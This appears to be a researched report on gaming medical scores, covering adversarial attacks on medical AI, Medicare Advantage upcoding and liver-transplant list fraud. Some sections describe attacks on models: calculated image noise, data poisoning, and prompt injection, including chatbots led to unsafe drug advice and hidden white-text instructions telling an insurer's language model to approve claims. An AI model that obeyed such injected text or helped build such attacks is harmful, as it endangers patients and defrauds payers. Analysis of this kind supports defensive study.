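| Vendors | Training data, weights, test results | Sales, regulatory approval | Possibly, if a regulator relies on an algorithm's reading |
| Outside intruders | Whatever they can break into | Ransom, stolen data | No; ransom is a more direct way to make money |

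Hospitals have the best reason to invest in software because they can spread its cost over many claims. According to the *FAQ*, they already spend up to $99,000 per physician per year on billing. Insurers rarely explain why they refuse a claim, so billing staff learn by trial and error which combinations of codes insurers accept. If a program did that search and chose only codes that a doctor could defend, the hospital would risk little even in an audit.

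An insurer has no reason to attack a model it uses to decide its own claims, but it can gain one when somebody else sets the rule. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski (2023), in *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, repeat a hypothetical case from Finlayson's team in which official guidelines oblige an insurer to pay for surgery on patients with diabetic eye disease. The insurer adds noise to the mildly positive photographs so that fewer patients qualify. In the opposite case, an eye doctor sticks a designed pattern on the camera lens, which makes every patient test positive without anyone altering a file.

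Vendors and drug companies have the easiest access. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a company whose trial depends on an algorithm's reading of scans before and after treatment. The company adds noise to the later scans so that the algorithm finds an improvement. Altering the scans might well work better than entering a false number, because an inspector could check the number against the scan, but an altered scan would look normal.

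Outsiders have shown little interest in scores. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) covered a 2026 conference where four contributors to new American guidelines on cybersecurity in imaging spoke. It reported unprecedented levels of attack on healthcare, but the threat in its headline was ransomware, which locks a hospital's files until the hospital pays. Finlayson notes in the *FAQ* that people have known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade, but few seem motivated to hurt patients that way.

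### Competing interests and cheap workarounds

Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2019 that medicine was a "plausible ground zero" for adversarial attacks outside the laboratory, mainly because of the money involved. American doctors and hospitals want to maximise what insurers pay, insurers want to minimise it, and software increasingly determines the outcome. Fraud was already common, and some of it was subtle, such as exaggerating how long an anaesthetic lasted. Medicine also has features that would help an attacker. Doctors often disagree about the right diagnosis, so a small change to a borderline case is hard to prove wrong, and hospitals are slow to update their computer systems.

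The Endocrine Society's advice to leave out the code for metabolic syndrome shows how low the cost can be. Every code on the claim is true, so q × F is close to zero and the omission pays even if it only sometimes works. Finlayson and colleagues observe that doctors can use such omissions to get the same result as upcoding without committing overt fraud.

They also describe how simple methods could give way to technical ones. Suppose an insurer will pay to remove a mole only if a classifier labels the photograph malignant. A dishonest clinic first submits photographs of other patients' moles. The clinic has a reason to add invisible noise to the real patient's photograph only once the insurer starts checking that each photograph belongs to the right patient.

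Slee (2019) replied in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning* that this account overlooks what people who work with automated systems already do. Slee defines a workaround as an input crafted to make a model correct a mistake, which makes it the reverse of an adversarial example. When a welfare system in Ontario began using software to decide benefits, caseworkers learned to enter clients' details in ways that produced the decisions they thought the law and the clients' needs required. A doctor who thinks a model is wrong can seldom change the model, but she can go through a slow appeal or quickly adjust the entry.

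Researchers in a laboratory know the right answer, so they can tell an attack from a workaround. In a clinic the right answer is often in doubt, and Slee argues that the data then can't be used to tell the two apart. A false entry that corrects a model's error still counts as gaming in the sense used here, since the patient's health hasn't changed, but it may lead to a better decision. Slee also argues that calling billing a security problem favors insurers, because it casts doctors as the attackers and neglects what insurers do to avoid paying. Finlayson and colleagues had suggested storing a digital fingerprint of each image when it is taken, to reveal later tampering. Slee objects that this check would stop workarounds as well as fraud.

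The two sides differ more about who is to blame than about what people do. Both describe doctors adjusting entries to get the decision they want, and neither had a case of anyone using calculated noise. Slee's point about cost fits the present better, since nobody needs calculated noise while a different code will do. But it may not hold once insurers block the easier methods. If the mole example is right, attacks using calculated noise should appear first where payers check ordinary entries most strictly.

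### Looking for a real case

Finlayson and colleagues had found no advanced attacks in healthcare by 2019. Four years later, Zbrzezny and Grzybowski also found no real-life attacks in the medical literature. Their review covered open-access research on eye disease, so it would probably have missed a case that surfaced in a court file or an insurer's fraud unit. They repeatedly asked the owners of commercial models to let them run test attacks, but no company agreed. Attacking the products through their public interfaces would have been expensive, the companies might have noticed a dozen nearly identical photographs, and the team could not have published the results.

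Other industries have looked harder for real attacks. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, and found no incident that came from adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company whose software detects phishing, the fake web pages that steal passwords. In July 2022 the software had been unsure about some 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data, and a small sample of the rest used tricks that had been known for decades. Their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "we cannot prove it (yet)".

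Some published lists of "real-world" attacks look more alarming than they should. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases mainly from a catalogue kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. One of the paper's categories covers attacks that academics carried out without malice, sometimes on live products, where it was unclear who else would have a motive. In 2026 *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated that nobody has concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade detection. It relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this claim rather than on a search of its own.

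The same confusion affects medical entries. Lee and colleagues ran an experiment, involving no patients, in which injected text led chatbots to recommend thalidomide in pregnancy. The AI Incident Database includes it through Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026), and the OECD lists it in its own incident monitor as *Medical AI Chatbots Vulnerable to Prompt Injection Attacks, Risking Harmful Advice* (2026).

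Larger counts of AI incidents record other problems. *Portraying Ethical Risks of Medical AI* reports that the OECD monitor recorded 6,926 incidents in 2024, 360 of them in healthcare, and lists the main causes as biased algorithms, privacy and security breaches, disputes over liability, and misuse. *Uncovering AI's hidden risks* (Denecke, Rivera-Romero and colleagues, 2026) sorted 295 health-related incidents from 2012 to 2025 into types such as bias, privacy violations and misinformation, and concluded that many more go unreported. Neither the databases nor reports from 2025 and 2026 appear to contain a confirmed case of someone using a technical attack to change a medical score for gain.

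### Are there no attacks, or does nobody notice them?

The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none have happened if few attacks would ever come to light. Suppose people had carried out 100 technical attacks on medical models, and each had a 1% chance that someone would recognise it and publish it. There would be a 37% chance that none had been published. If the chance for each attack were 10%, the chance that none had been published would fall to about 1 in 38,000.

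The true number of attacks is unknown, but there are reasons to think the recorded number is too low. Many developers wouldn't recognise an attack. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites interviews in which 24% of the machine-learning practitioners had heard of none of the common types of attack, and says that attacks are far more frequent than many practitioners realise. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contributors to the AI Incident Database fill in its optional classification fields inconsistently, so searching by type of attack is unreliable. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for better incident datasets and a way to report near misses.

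Some attacks would also look like ordinary faults. In the hypothetical case of the poisoned radiology system in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, staff mistake the missed cancers for a familiar health disparity, and a review of patient outcomes reveals the cause years later. The same research describes people who book many normal-looking visits and recite scripted histories, so that the software that writes up consultations learns from false data. In an interview published by Karolinska Institutet (2026), one of the researchers called this "hypothetical threat modelling, not a documented incident".

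The empty databases are weak evidence that nobody has tried a technical attack, because hardly anyone examines medical images for calculated noise. Ransomware shows up in the record because the attacker has to demand money, and false billing because payers employ people to look for it. A better reason to think technical attacks are rare is that most people who want a different score can get one more easily by entering different information.

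### What cheaper attacks would change

AI agents like the ones Eniolade tested have made technical attacks easier, and attacks on language models may take no programming. AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note* quotes Akinci D'Antonoli, a speaker at a radiology congress, as saying that anyone with an internet connection and some curiosity can now attempt them.

Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (March 2026) reported that the security firm Mindgard had manipulated the public chatbot of Doctronic, a company whose AI renews some prescriptions in Utah, into giving dangerous drug advice. A Mindgard executive called it one of the easiest targets of his career. This was a test, and the chatbot was separate from the system Utah uses. Doctronic's co-founder told MedCity News (2026) that unsafe text "doesn't authorize a prescription", and that the Utah system can't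 issue new prescriptions or renew controlled drugs. Those limits reduce G, the gain from an attack, whatever a user gets the chatbot to write.

Lower costs make almost no difference to a plain false entry. In the invented case, cutting the $20 cost to nothing raises the break-even chance of getting caught from 24.8% to 25%. Lower costs matter much more for the technical attack. If an AI agent could build the $60,000 tool for $600, the tool would pay for itself after one claim instead of 100, and a small clinic could afford it as easily as a hospital chain. The agent would still have to learn how the insurer's model responds. Without a copy of the model, it would have to submit trial claims, and a run of nearly identical ones might attract attention.

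When an insurer's language model reads a clinic's letters, the clinic can put the attack in the letter itself. A hidden instruction to approve the claim, such as white text on a white page, is easy to write but risky. The insurer keeps the letter, and the clinic can't pass off hidden text as a mistake the way it could an extra diagnosis. The clinic would be safer using visible phrases that it has noticed the model tends to approve. If those phrases are also true, an auditor would have trouble telling them from a doctor's ordinary effort to get a patient treated.

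## What does the inflation of Medicare payment scores show?

Medicare Advantage, the part of US Medicare run by private insurers, is the best-measured case of a health score that people have a financial incentive to raise. About 35 million people belonged to one of its plans in 2025. The government pays a plan a fixed amount for each member, and pays more for members whose records list more serious conditions. In traditional Medicare, the government mostly pays doctors for the services they provide, so a longer list of diagnoses earns them little. Researchers can therefore compare how sick similar patients appear in their records with and without a reward for recording more diagnoses. Insurers didn't need to attack a model to produce the difference, which has cost tens of billions of dollars a year.

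### From diagnosis to payment

Doctors and hospitals attach diagnosis codes to the care they provide, and the plan sends those codes to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. CMS sorts the codes that count towards payment into "hierarchical condition categories". If a patient's codes fall into several grades of the same illness, usually only the most severe grade counts. Each category has a coefficient, the amount it adds to a patient's expected cost as a share of the average patient's expected cost. CMS adds up the coefficients for a patient's age, sex and conditions to get the score, and a score of 1 means an average expected cost.

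The score is an ordinary regression formula. CMS fits its coefficients to the claims of traditional Medicare patients and publishes them. Before the score is calculated, some plans use AI tools to search medical charts for codes to submit.

Congress knew that plans would record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare does, so the law requires CMS to cut every plan's scores by at least 5.9%. Suppose a plan receives a base rate of $1,100 a month for an average member, and it adds one condition with a coefficient of 0.30 to somebody's record:

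$1,100 × 0.30 × (1 − 0.059) × 12 ≈ $3,726 a year

The plan receives this money even if it spends nothing on treating the condition. The calculation above omits that CMS divides all scores by a common factor to keep the average at 1. With the 2026 factor of 1.067, the added condition brings $3,492.

*Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), by the American health policy research group KFF, works through a similar case with real coefficients. A 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure has a raw score of 1.034, and a plan with a base rate of $12,000 a year receives $10,943 for him. If a chart review shows that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity, that one code adds 0.186 to his raw score and raises the payment by 18%, to $12,911.

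### How much higher the scores are

The most widely cited estimates come from the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, or MedPAC, an independent body that advises Congress. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) compares plan members' scores with those of similar patients in traditional Medicare:

| Year | Scores above traditional Medicare | After the 5.9% cut | Extra payments |
|---|---|---|---|
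| 2023 | 17% | 10% | $38 billion |
| 2024 | 14% | 8% | $33 billion |
| 2025 (projected) | 12% | 6% | $28 billion |
| 2026 (projected) | 10% | 4% | $22 billion |

The cut removes more than half of the projected gap for 2026. CMS would have to reduce scores by 9.3% to remove all of it. CMS has the power to cut scores by more than the legal minimum but has never done so.

MedPAC also estimates that Medicare will pay plans $76 billion more in 2026 than the same people would cost in traditional Medicare. Most of this, about $57 billion, comes from favourable selection, which means that people who cost less than their scores predict are more likely to join a private plan. Two 75-year-olds with diabetes may have the same score even though one rarely sees a doctor. If that one joins a plan, the plan profits without anyone changing a record. Without selection and coding, plans would cost about $3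 billion less than traditional Medicare, which is why the parts add up to $76 billion. Quoting the $76 billion as the cost of upcoding overstates MedPAC's figure for coding more than threefold.

Scores differ widely between insurers. Among the ten largest in 2024, they ranged from about 8% below the level of traditional Medicare to about 20% above it. The uniform cut takes money from insurers that code lightly and still leaves heavy coders with substantial extra payments. *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage* (2025) analysed 697 contracts held by 193 insurers. AJMC (2025) reported that the study estimated the extra revenue for 2021 at $33 billion, with 42% going to UnitedHealth Group. MedPAC's estimate for that year is $21 billion, so the totals depend heavily on the method.

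A plan can use the extra money to attract members. MedPAC gives the example of two plans that cover the same people at the same cost. One has an average score of 0.97, and the other, which codes more diagnoses, has 1.03. The first can afford extra benefits worth $15 a month per member, and the second can afford $52. That is more than the $49 offered by a third plan that has the top quality rating and earns a bonus for it. An insurer that prefers not to code more intensively therefore risks losing customers to one that does.

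### How researchers estimate the gap

Nobody can observe the score a plan's member would have had in traditional Medicare. MedPAC estimates the difference from four national averages, which MedPAC (2023) set out when it adopted the method:

Coding intensity = (plan score ÷ traditional score) ÷ (plan demographic score ÷ traditional demographic score) − 1

The demographic scores predict costs without using diagnoses, based only on age, sex, eligibility for Medicaid (the programme for people with low incomes) and whether the person lives in an institution. Suppose plan members have an average score of 1.155 and traditional patients have 1.00, while their demographic scores are 1.05 and 1.00. Demographics would make the plan members' score 5% higher, and MedPAC would attribute the remaining 10% increase, from 1.05 to 1.155, to coding.

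This method assumes that people with the same demographics are equally sick in Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare. If Medicare Advantage members were really sicker, the method would count their additional illnesses as extra coding. When MedPAC added other characteristics to the comparison, the result barely changed.

Laboratory tests provide better support because they don't depend on what anyone chose to code. MedPAC cites a 2025 study by Oseran and colleagues that used test results and medical records. Diabetes was more common among plan members than among patients in traditional Medicare, but obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were not. Yet according to Kronick and colleagues, the data that plans submit for payment show obesity 96% more often than in traditional Medicare, and moderate kidney disease 56% more often.

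Geruso and Layton (2020) avoided the assumption by averaging the scores of everyone on Medicare in a county, whether they had chosen a private plan or traditional Medicare. Moving to a private plan does not change a person's health, so if private plans and traditional Medicare coded alike, the county's average score would stay the same as plans gained members. If plans code more, the average rises with their share of the county's Medicare population. For example, if 10 of every 100 people move to plans that raise their scores by 6%, the county's average goes up by 0.6% although nobody is any sicker.

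Scores did rise in this way. In the first year after people joined a plan, their scores grew about 6% faster than in traditional Medicare, and in the second year about 2% faster. Favourable selection can't explain the result, because healthy people who switch count towards the county's average both before and after they switch. The design could still mislead if a county's population got sicker for some other reason just as plans were growing there. But it relies on a different assumption from MedPAC's and gives a result in the same direction. Several newer studies do too, and their estimates are all slightly higher than MedPAC's.

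### Chart reviews, home visits and AI

Plans have two main ways to find diagnoses that doctors did not report. In a chart review, the plan's staff or contractors read medical records in search of conditions that are missing from the claims. In a health risk assessment, a clinician asks the member about their health, either at a yearly check-up or during a home visit that the plan arranges. MedPAC looked for conditions that appeared in one of these sources in 2022 but in no record of a doctor or hospital treating the patient that year:

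| Source | Conditions found | Found nowhere else | Resulting payments in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart reviews | 33.2 million | 9.0 million | $24 billion |
| Health risk assessments | 17.1 million | 5.7 million | $15 billion |

The two sources overlap, and together they brought in about $34 billion, or about half of all the coding intensity that year.

A diagnosis without treatment may still be correct. The illness may be mild, or the plan may be neglecting it. But the illness may also have ended years ago, or the member may have misremembered what a doctor once said. In each case, the plan receives the average cost of treating the condition even though nobody treated it.

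Home visits accounted for only about a fifth of the money from assessments, or roughly $3 billion, though they get most of the publicity. The rest came from yearly check-ups. UnitedHealth's home-visit programme, HouseCalls, has faced accusations of inflating diagnoses. In July 2026 the company said that an outside review had found support in patients' medical records for almost 97% of the diagnoses (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *External audit of UnitedHealth senior home visits finds most diagnoses supported*). Even if that is right, it does not settle MedPAC's question, because a diagnosis can be true and recorded even if no doctor treated it and traditional Medicare would not have listed it.

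Computers make the search more efficient. A plan already has its members' claims and prescriptions, so it can flag someone who takes insulin but has no code for diabetes. According to MedPAC, some plans and vendors also appear to use AI to pick out the charts most likely to produce revenue. MedPAC cites 2020 material from Optum, which UnitedHealth owns, and Blue Health Intelligence. KFF also mentions AI tools in chart reviews. Neither MedPAC nor KFF estimates how much of the $24 billion depends on these tools, and a nurse with a list of insulin prescriptions could find many of the same codes.

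Which errors a plan looks for may matter more than the technology it uses to find them. Suppose a plan reviews 1,000 charts and could find 80 conditions that are missing from the claims and 50 that are on the claims but have no support in the chart. If each is worth $3,726, searching for both kinds of error brings in a net $111,780. Searching only for missing codes brings in $298,080, and all 80 of the added codes may be true. Such a one-sided search is selective recording on a large scale, and a tool that ranks charts by expected revenue does it automatically.

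Plans also pay doctors to look for more diagnoses. Some send physicians a form listing conditions that the plan suspects, and pay for each completed form or each code. Others buy the doctors' practices. A working paper by Meyers and colleagues (2025), which MedPAC describes, followed patients whose primary care doctor joined a corporate practice. Their risk scores rose by 25% after two years and 35% after five, but they did not use more care, and scores calculated from their prescriptions did not rise. They are unlikely to have become a third sicker without needing more treatment or more drugs.

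### Redesigning the formula

CMS responded by phasing in version 28 of the formula (V28) between 2024 and 2026. V28 dropped about 2,000 diagnosis codes that plans could easily add and that were only weakly related to patients' health. These included codes for angina, a type of chest pain. The fifth of plans that coded most heavily had recorded angina 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare did.

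Plans had been reporting fewer uncomplicated cases of diabetes than traditional Medicare and far more with complications, which paid better. CMS kept the diagnosis in V28 but gave all three grades of diabetes the same coefficient, so a plan gains nothing by choosing a more severe one. This loses some accuracy, because a patient with complications may cost more to treat.

MedPAC measured the effect by scoring the same patients in 2024 under both formulas. Plan scores were about 18% above traditional Medicare under the old version and 9% above it under V28. The reduction was largest for insurers that had coded most heavily. Scores fell by an average of 23.3 percentage points for insurers that had been more than 25% above traditional Medicare, by 11.5 points for those between 20% and 25% above it, and hardly at all for those below it. However, three insurers that had been between 14.5% and 14.9%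 above traditional Medicare ended up 0.5%, 8.6% and 11.8% above it, probably because they had relied on different codes.

These figures come from the first year, when V28 determined only a third of each payment and insurers had little time to adapt. After CMS made a similar change in 2014, coding intensity grew faster than usual for a year. In the game that Hardt and colleagues describe, the scorer sets its rule once, knowing how people will respond. CMS has to set a new rule every few years and then observe how insurers respond. CMS's spending projection would be more reliable if it knew the response in advance, and MedPAC says that its own projection for 2026 does not explicitly account for one.

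The savings could still be large. CRFB, a group that campaigns for lower federal deficits, estimates in *New Data Suggests MA Overpayments of $1.2 Trillion Over the Next Decade* that upcoding will cost the government about $470 billion through 2035, about a third less than it expected before the new figures.

In 2027 CMS will also stop paying for diagnoses from "unlinked" chart reviews, which don't connect the condition to any visit. It expects this to lower payments by 1.5%. KFF found that unlinked reviews supplied only a third of the diagnoses that chart reviews added in 2022. Insurers may also try harder to find a visit to link each diagnosis to. Fiedler (2026), in a comment letter on the proposal, warned that if insurers recover most of these diagnoses, CMS will need an even larger across-the-board cut to make the payments fair.

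### The case against MedPAC's estimates

In January 2026 four CMS leaders, Albanese, Aramanda, Brooks and Klomp, published an analysis that seemed to show a much smaller gap. They applied V28 to data from 2022, before it was in use, and found that 1.5 to 2.0 percentage points would have remained after the 5.9% cut.

Insurers' advocates welcomed this. The Better Medicare Alliance, which lobbies for the private plans, issued a memo titled *MedPAC*, in which Buck (2026) compared the new figure with MedPAC's estimate of 10% and concluded that MedPAC's method had "major flaws". According to Health Affairs (2026), the Wall Street Journal's editorial board cited the same analysis and called on Congress to defund MedPAC.

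But the two numbers measure different things. MedPAC's 10% was for 2022 under the formula CMS used at the time, and the CMS leaders also estimated 10% for that formula. Their lower figure describes what would have happened in 2022 if V28 had already applied. USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026) points out that the CMS leaders even used MedPAC's method. One of its two authors is a former vice chair of MedPAC, but KFF reaches the same conclusion.

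The remaining difference, between 2% and MedPAC's 4% for 2026, is mostly because the two figures are for different years. MedPAC estimated 17% before the cut in both 2022 and 2023, and assumes growth of 0.7 points a year after that. Three years of growth at that rate would raise the CMS leaders' figure to between 3.6 and 4.1 points.

The lower figure also assumes that insurers would have kept coding exactly as before. In *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage*, a commentary published with the analysis, Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026) conclude that the figure therefore probably overstates the benefit of V28. Ippolito told Health Affairs that insurers "reoptimize" whenever the rules change.

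Other objections are stronger. Buck cites a report by the Healthcare Leadership Council, an industry group, which found that a new method had nearly quadrupled MedPAC's estimate of overpayments for 2024 although nothing in the programme had changed. The Schaeffer authors reply that the method has improved and that the report did not offer a better one. But MedPAC's projections do change. In March 2025 it expected scores to be 16% above those in traditional Medicare that year, and a year later it lowered the figure to 12%. About half of the change came from the first real data on V28, and most of the rest came from slower growth. Its projection of 10% for 2026 could change by as much.

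AHIP, the insurers' trade association, makes a weaker argument in *CMS effectively rebuts MedPAC estimates on coding intensity in Medicare* (2025). It treats CMS's decision to keep the cut at 5.9% as evidence that the true gap is no larger. But CMS has made the same decision every year, including years for which its own leaders now put the gap well above 5.9%.

The insurers' most important argument is that their records are more complete. Doctors in traditional Medicare have little reason to list every condition, so plans that list them all may be describing their patients more accurately. MedPAC accepts that more complete records explain part of the gap, and that the available data cannot be used to separate this effect from fraud.

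A plan can be overpaid even if its records are accurate, because CMS calculates the coefficients from the less complete records of traditional Medicare. Suppose that 20 of every 100 patients have a condition that adds $4,000 a year to a basic cost of $10,000, and that doctors in traditional Medicare record it for only 10 of them. The regression treats the other 10 as patients without the condition. Their treatment raises the average cost of that group to $10,444, so the condition appears to add only $3,556. These 100 patients cost traditional Medicare $1,080,000. A plan that correctly records the condition for all 20 would receive about $1,115,600 for the same people. This is 3.3% too much, even though the plan submitted no false codes, because the basic payment already includes part of the cost of the unrecorded cases.

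So the accuracy of the codes matters a great deal for deciding whether an insurer has done wrong, but much less for deciding whether Medicare pays too much. Insurers can still argue that the extra money buys something worthwhile, such as dental care or lower fees for members, which MedPAC's estimate does not address. MedPAC's chair, Amol Navathe, defended the analysis at an insurers' lobby event in September 2026 (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event*).

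### Audits, settlements and the False Claims Act

Enforcement covers only codes that the medical record does not support. Medicare's rules require each diagnosis to come from a hospital stay, an outpatient hospital visit or a face-to-face appointment, and to have evidence in the patient's chart. CMS checks this after paying, through risk adjustment data validation audits. Auditors compare a sample of members' codes with their charts, and the plan repays the money for any unsupported codes.

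For years these audits were small. CMS recovered $13.7 million from its audits of 37 contracts for 2007, because it sought repayment only for the 7,437 people it sampled. It sampled 201 people per contract, so a plan with errors in the records of 10% of its 100,000 members would have made repayments for about 20 members instead of 10,000.

In 2023 CMS adopted a rule that would let it apply the error rate in a sample to a much larger group of members, and in 2025 it announced that it would audit every eligible contract. Humana, one of the largest insurers, sued over CMS's withdrawal of a promised allowance for errors in traditional Medicare's own records, which affect the coefficients. A federal court in Texas struck down the rule in September 2025 because of how CMS had changed its justification. CMS has appealed, and in March 2026 MedPAC described the scope of future recoveries as uncertain.

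Auditors have so many contracts to examine that they have to choose where to look first. *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage*, from September 2026, proposes ranking contracts by coding intensity, much as Chang and colleagues suggested ranking insurers by their readiness to game.

The health department's inspector general, which runs separate audits, reported in September 2026 that a Humana plan and a UnitedHealthcare plan in Wisconsin had together been overpaid almost $180 million in 2020 and 2021, according to *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026). UnitedHealthcare's share was at least $46.9 million, according to *Minnesota-based UnitedHealthcare overbilled Medicaid by $47 million* (Cathell, 2026), whose headline says Medicaid instead of Medicare.

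Some of the inspector general's audits find high error rates that are easy to misread. RISE Health's *OIG audit roundup* describes one in which the charts failed to support the diagnosis in 254 of 294 sampled cases. The auditors had deliberately chosen codes that plans often get wrong, such as acute stroke, which a clinic may keep recording long after the patient has left hospital. The result is therefore weak evidence about the other codes that the plan submitted.

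The largest sums come from legal settlements. In August 2026 The Villages Health, a Florida medical group that Humana had bought the year before, agreed to pay $542 million. The Justice Department said the group had fabricated diagnosis codes for its Medicare Advantage patients from 2020 to 2024 (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Humana-owned Villages Health agrees to $542M settlement for overbilling Medicare*). The same week, Monogram, a home health company that had contracts with Cigna and Humana, agreed to pay $2.4 million to settle the department's allegation that it had inflated its patients' codes (Mukherjee, 2026, *Monogram Health to pay $2.4M to settle Medicare Advantage upcoding allegations*).

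The government's main legal tool is the False Claims Act. It applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money, and "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each claim. For a false code worth $3,726, the damages alone could come to $11,178, which could change the result of the cost-benefit test if the chance of getting caught is high enough. A true diagnosis is not a false claim, so it carries no penalty, even if the plan looked for it because it raises payment.

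One-way chart reviews are harder to classify. Several lawsuits, including cases against UnitedHealth and Anthem, allege that insurers used chart reviews to add codes but not to check the codes they had already submitted. Some also allege that an insurer knew certain codes had no support. The added codes may all be true, so the legal argument concerns the earlier ones, which the insurer's executives have certified as accurate to the best of their knowledge. In the invented review of 1,000 charts, the plan's legal risk comes from the 50 unsupported codes it never looked for, and correcting them would cost it $186,300.

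## Can gaming change who is treated first?

An insurer that inflates its members' risk scores costs Medicare money, but when a hospital inflates a patient's urgency on an organ waiting list, another patient may miss a transplant. American registries record who received each organ and how ill they were, and German auditors have checked waiting-list data against patients' charts. The evidence of gaming is therefore much stronger for transplants than for ambulance calls, emergency departments or hospital alerts.

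### What can raise a liver score

MELD, the score that ranks most liver transplant candidates, originally used only three blood values: creatinine, bilirubin and INR. According to Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 2017), a patient with a score of 6 has a 1% chance of dying within three months, while the maximum score of 40 corresponds to a 98% chance. Germany offers each liver first to the most acute emergencies and people who need several organs, then to other suitable patients from the highest score to the lowest. Doctors must follow this order even if they know that someone lower on the list needs the liver more.

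Blood values are harder to manipulate than a doctor's opinion, but the German rules let one of them depend on whether the hospital reported dialysis. Dialysis removes creatinine from the blood, so a patient with failing kidneys looks healthier on the test. To correct for this, the rules set creatinine to its maximum, 4.0 milligrams per decilitre, for anyone who had dialysis twice in the week before the test. A hospital could get the maximum value by reporting two sessions that never took place.

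A patient with a creatinine of 1.2, a bilirubin of 3 and an INR of 1.6 has a MELD score of 18 under the original formula. Reporting two dialysis sessions raises the creatinine value used in the formula to 4.0 and the score to 29. Getting the same increase from bilirubin would require reporting 63 instead of 3, which any liver specialist would question.

Doctors can also tamper with the blood sample. OCCRP's *Germany* repeats a report in the Guardian that doctors at a Munich clinic had mixed urine into patients' blood samples. Urine contains far more creatinine than blood does, so an accurate measurement of the adulterated sample would have shown raised creatinine. A doctor could instead raise a patient's INR by prescribing a blood-thinning drug. The patient's chart would then contain no false entry, and an auditor would have to ask why the doctor prescribed the drug.

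### Intensive care in Chicago

Before March 2002, an American hospital could move a patient up the liver transplant waiting list without altering a blood test. Patients in intensive care went ahead of all other patients, however long the others had waited (Snyder, 2010, *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market*). The rule used admission to intensive care as a sign of severe illness, but the hospital decided whom to admit.

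In 2003 state and federal officials accused three Chicago hospitals of exaggerating patients' illnesses to get them livers sooner. CBS News' *Transplant List Funny Business?* reported that one patient at the University of Illinois Medical Center, whom doctors had certified as seven days from death, dressed as a clown and entertained people at a blood drive in a hospital lobby. According to press accounts that Snyder cites, other patients spent weekends at home, and one was at dinner in a restaurant when he heard that a liver was available.

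Northwestern and one of the other hospitals settled without admitting wrongdoing, according to Southeast Missourian's *Feds accuse three hospitals of skewing organ transplant list*. The University of Illinois did not settle until November 2003. Violation Tracker, a database of corporate penalties, lists its settlement as $2,003,290. The higher figure in Relias Media's *Hospital pays $2.3M in lawsuit alleging favoritism* probably includes the nearly $300,000 that the university paid to the whistleblower's lawyers.

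The government brought these cases as fraud against its payment programmes, because it had paid for intensive care that patients didn't need. It therefore didn't have to prove that anyone had missed out on a liver. The federal prosecutor said the hospital had placed its patients ahead of others in the region. Officials had no evidence that anyone had died as a result, although some doctors thought it possible.

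### What happened when the rule changed

On 1 March 2002, MELD replaced intensive care and waiting time as the basis for liver transplant priority. If hospitals had been using intensive care only for patients who needed it, the share of transplant patients who came from intensive care should have changed little. Snyder compared all US liver transplants in the year before the change (5,221) with those in the year after (5,368). That share fell from 24.4% to 13.4%, even though the average patient was slightly sicker at transplant, with MELD rising from 18.3 to 20.0.

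Snyder also separated the 50 local areas within which hospitals shared livers into those with one transplant centre and those with more. In 23 areas, the only centre had no local rival whose patients its own could overtake.

| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Share of transplants from intensive care, one centre | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| Share of transplants from intensive care, several centres | 26.8% | 14.1% |
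| Average MELD of those patients, one centre | 29.4 | 30.7 |
| Average MELD of those patients, several centres | 26.0 | 31.3 |

Intensive-care use fell much more where centres competed than in areas with a single centre. Before the change, intensive-care patients at the competing centres were also healthier than those at single centres, but not afterwards. A general trend in medicine would not easily explain both results. When Snyder allowed for differences between areas in the scarcity of livers, the number of transplants and the prestige of the hospitals, the fall in intensive-care use remained, but the result for how sick those patients were became less certain. Snyder also cautions that competition itself may not be the cause, because the number of centres was not randomly assigned.

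Snyder describes an earlier study of heart transplants, by Scanlon and colleagues, that found a similar pattern. Areas with more transplant centres had more patients in the most urgent category, but this link disappeared after 1999, when stricter rules made the category less subjective.

Snyder found no sign that the gaming had sent livers to healthier patients overall. If it had, the average MELD at transplant should have risen most in areas with many centres once the gaming stopped. In one of the main tests, each additional centre changed the rise by −0.05 points. The data were compatible with a change of at most +0.66 points, which would correspond to a 0.3% difference in one-year survival. Snyder attributes this to rival centres each moving their own sickest patients into intensive care, so that their efforts largely cancelled out.

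That result is reassuring about the national average, but it can't rule out gaming by the Chicago hospitals. A few patients jumping the queue in one city would barely change that average. It also wouldn't change if a patient overtook someone equally sick whose hospital had followed the rules.

### The German scandal

Germany's MELD system had no intensive-care rule to exploit, but hospitals supplied the data and some falsified it. The fraud became public in August 2012, after an anonymous caller reported irregularities at the university hospital in Göttingen. *A revealing scandal* (Rehsmann, 2023) reports that investigators found falsified records in 75% of the cases they examined there, and manipulation in 32% of cases at another clinic. The director of the second clinic, where Rehsmann did anthropological fieldwork, told her that management had pressed for more operations, and that liver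 transplants had risen from 47 a year to 85 in the year the fraud came to light.

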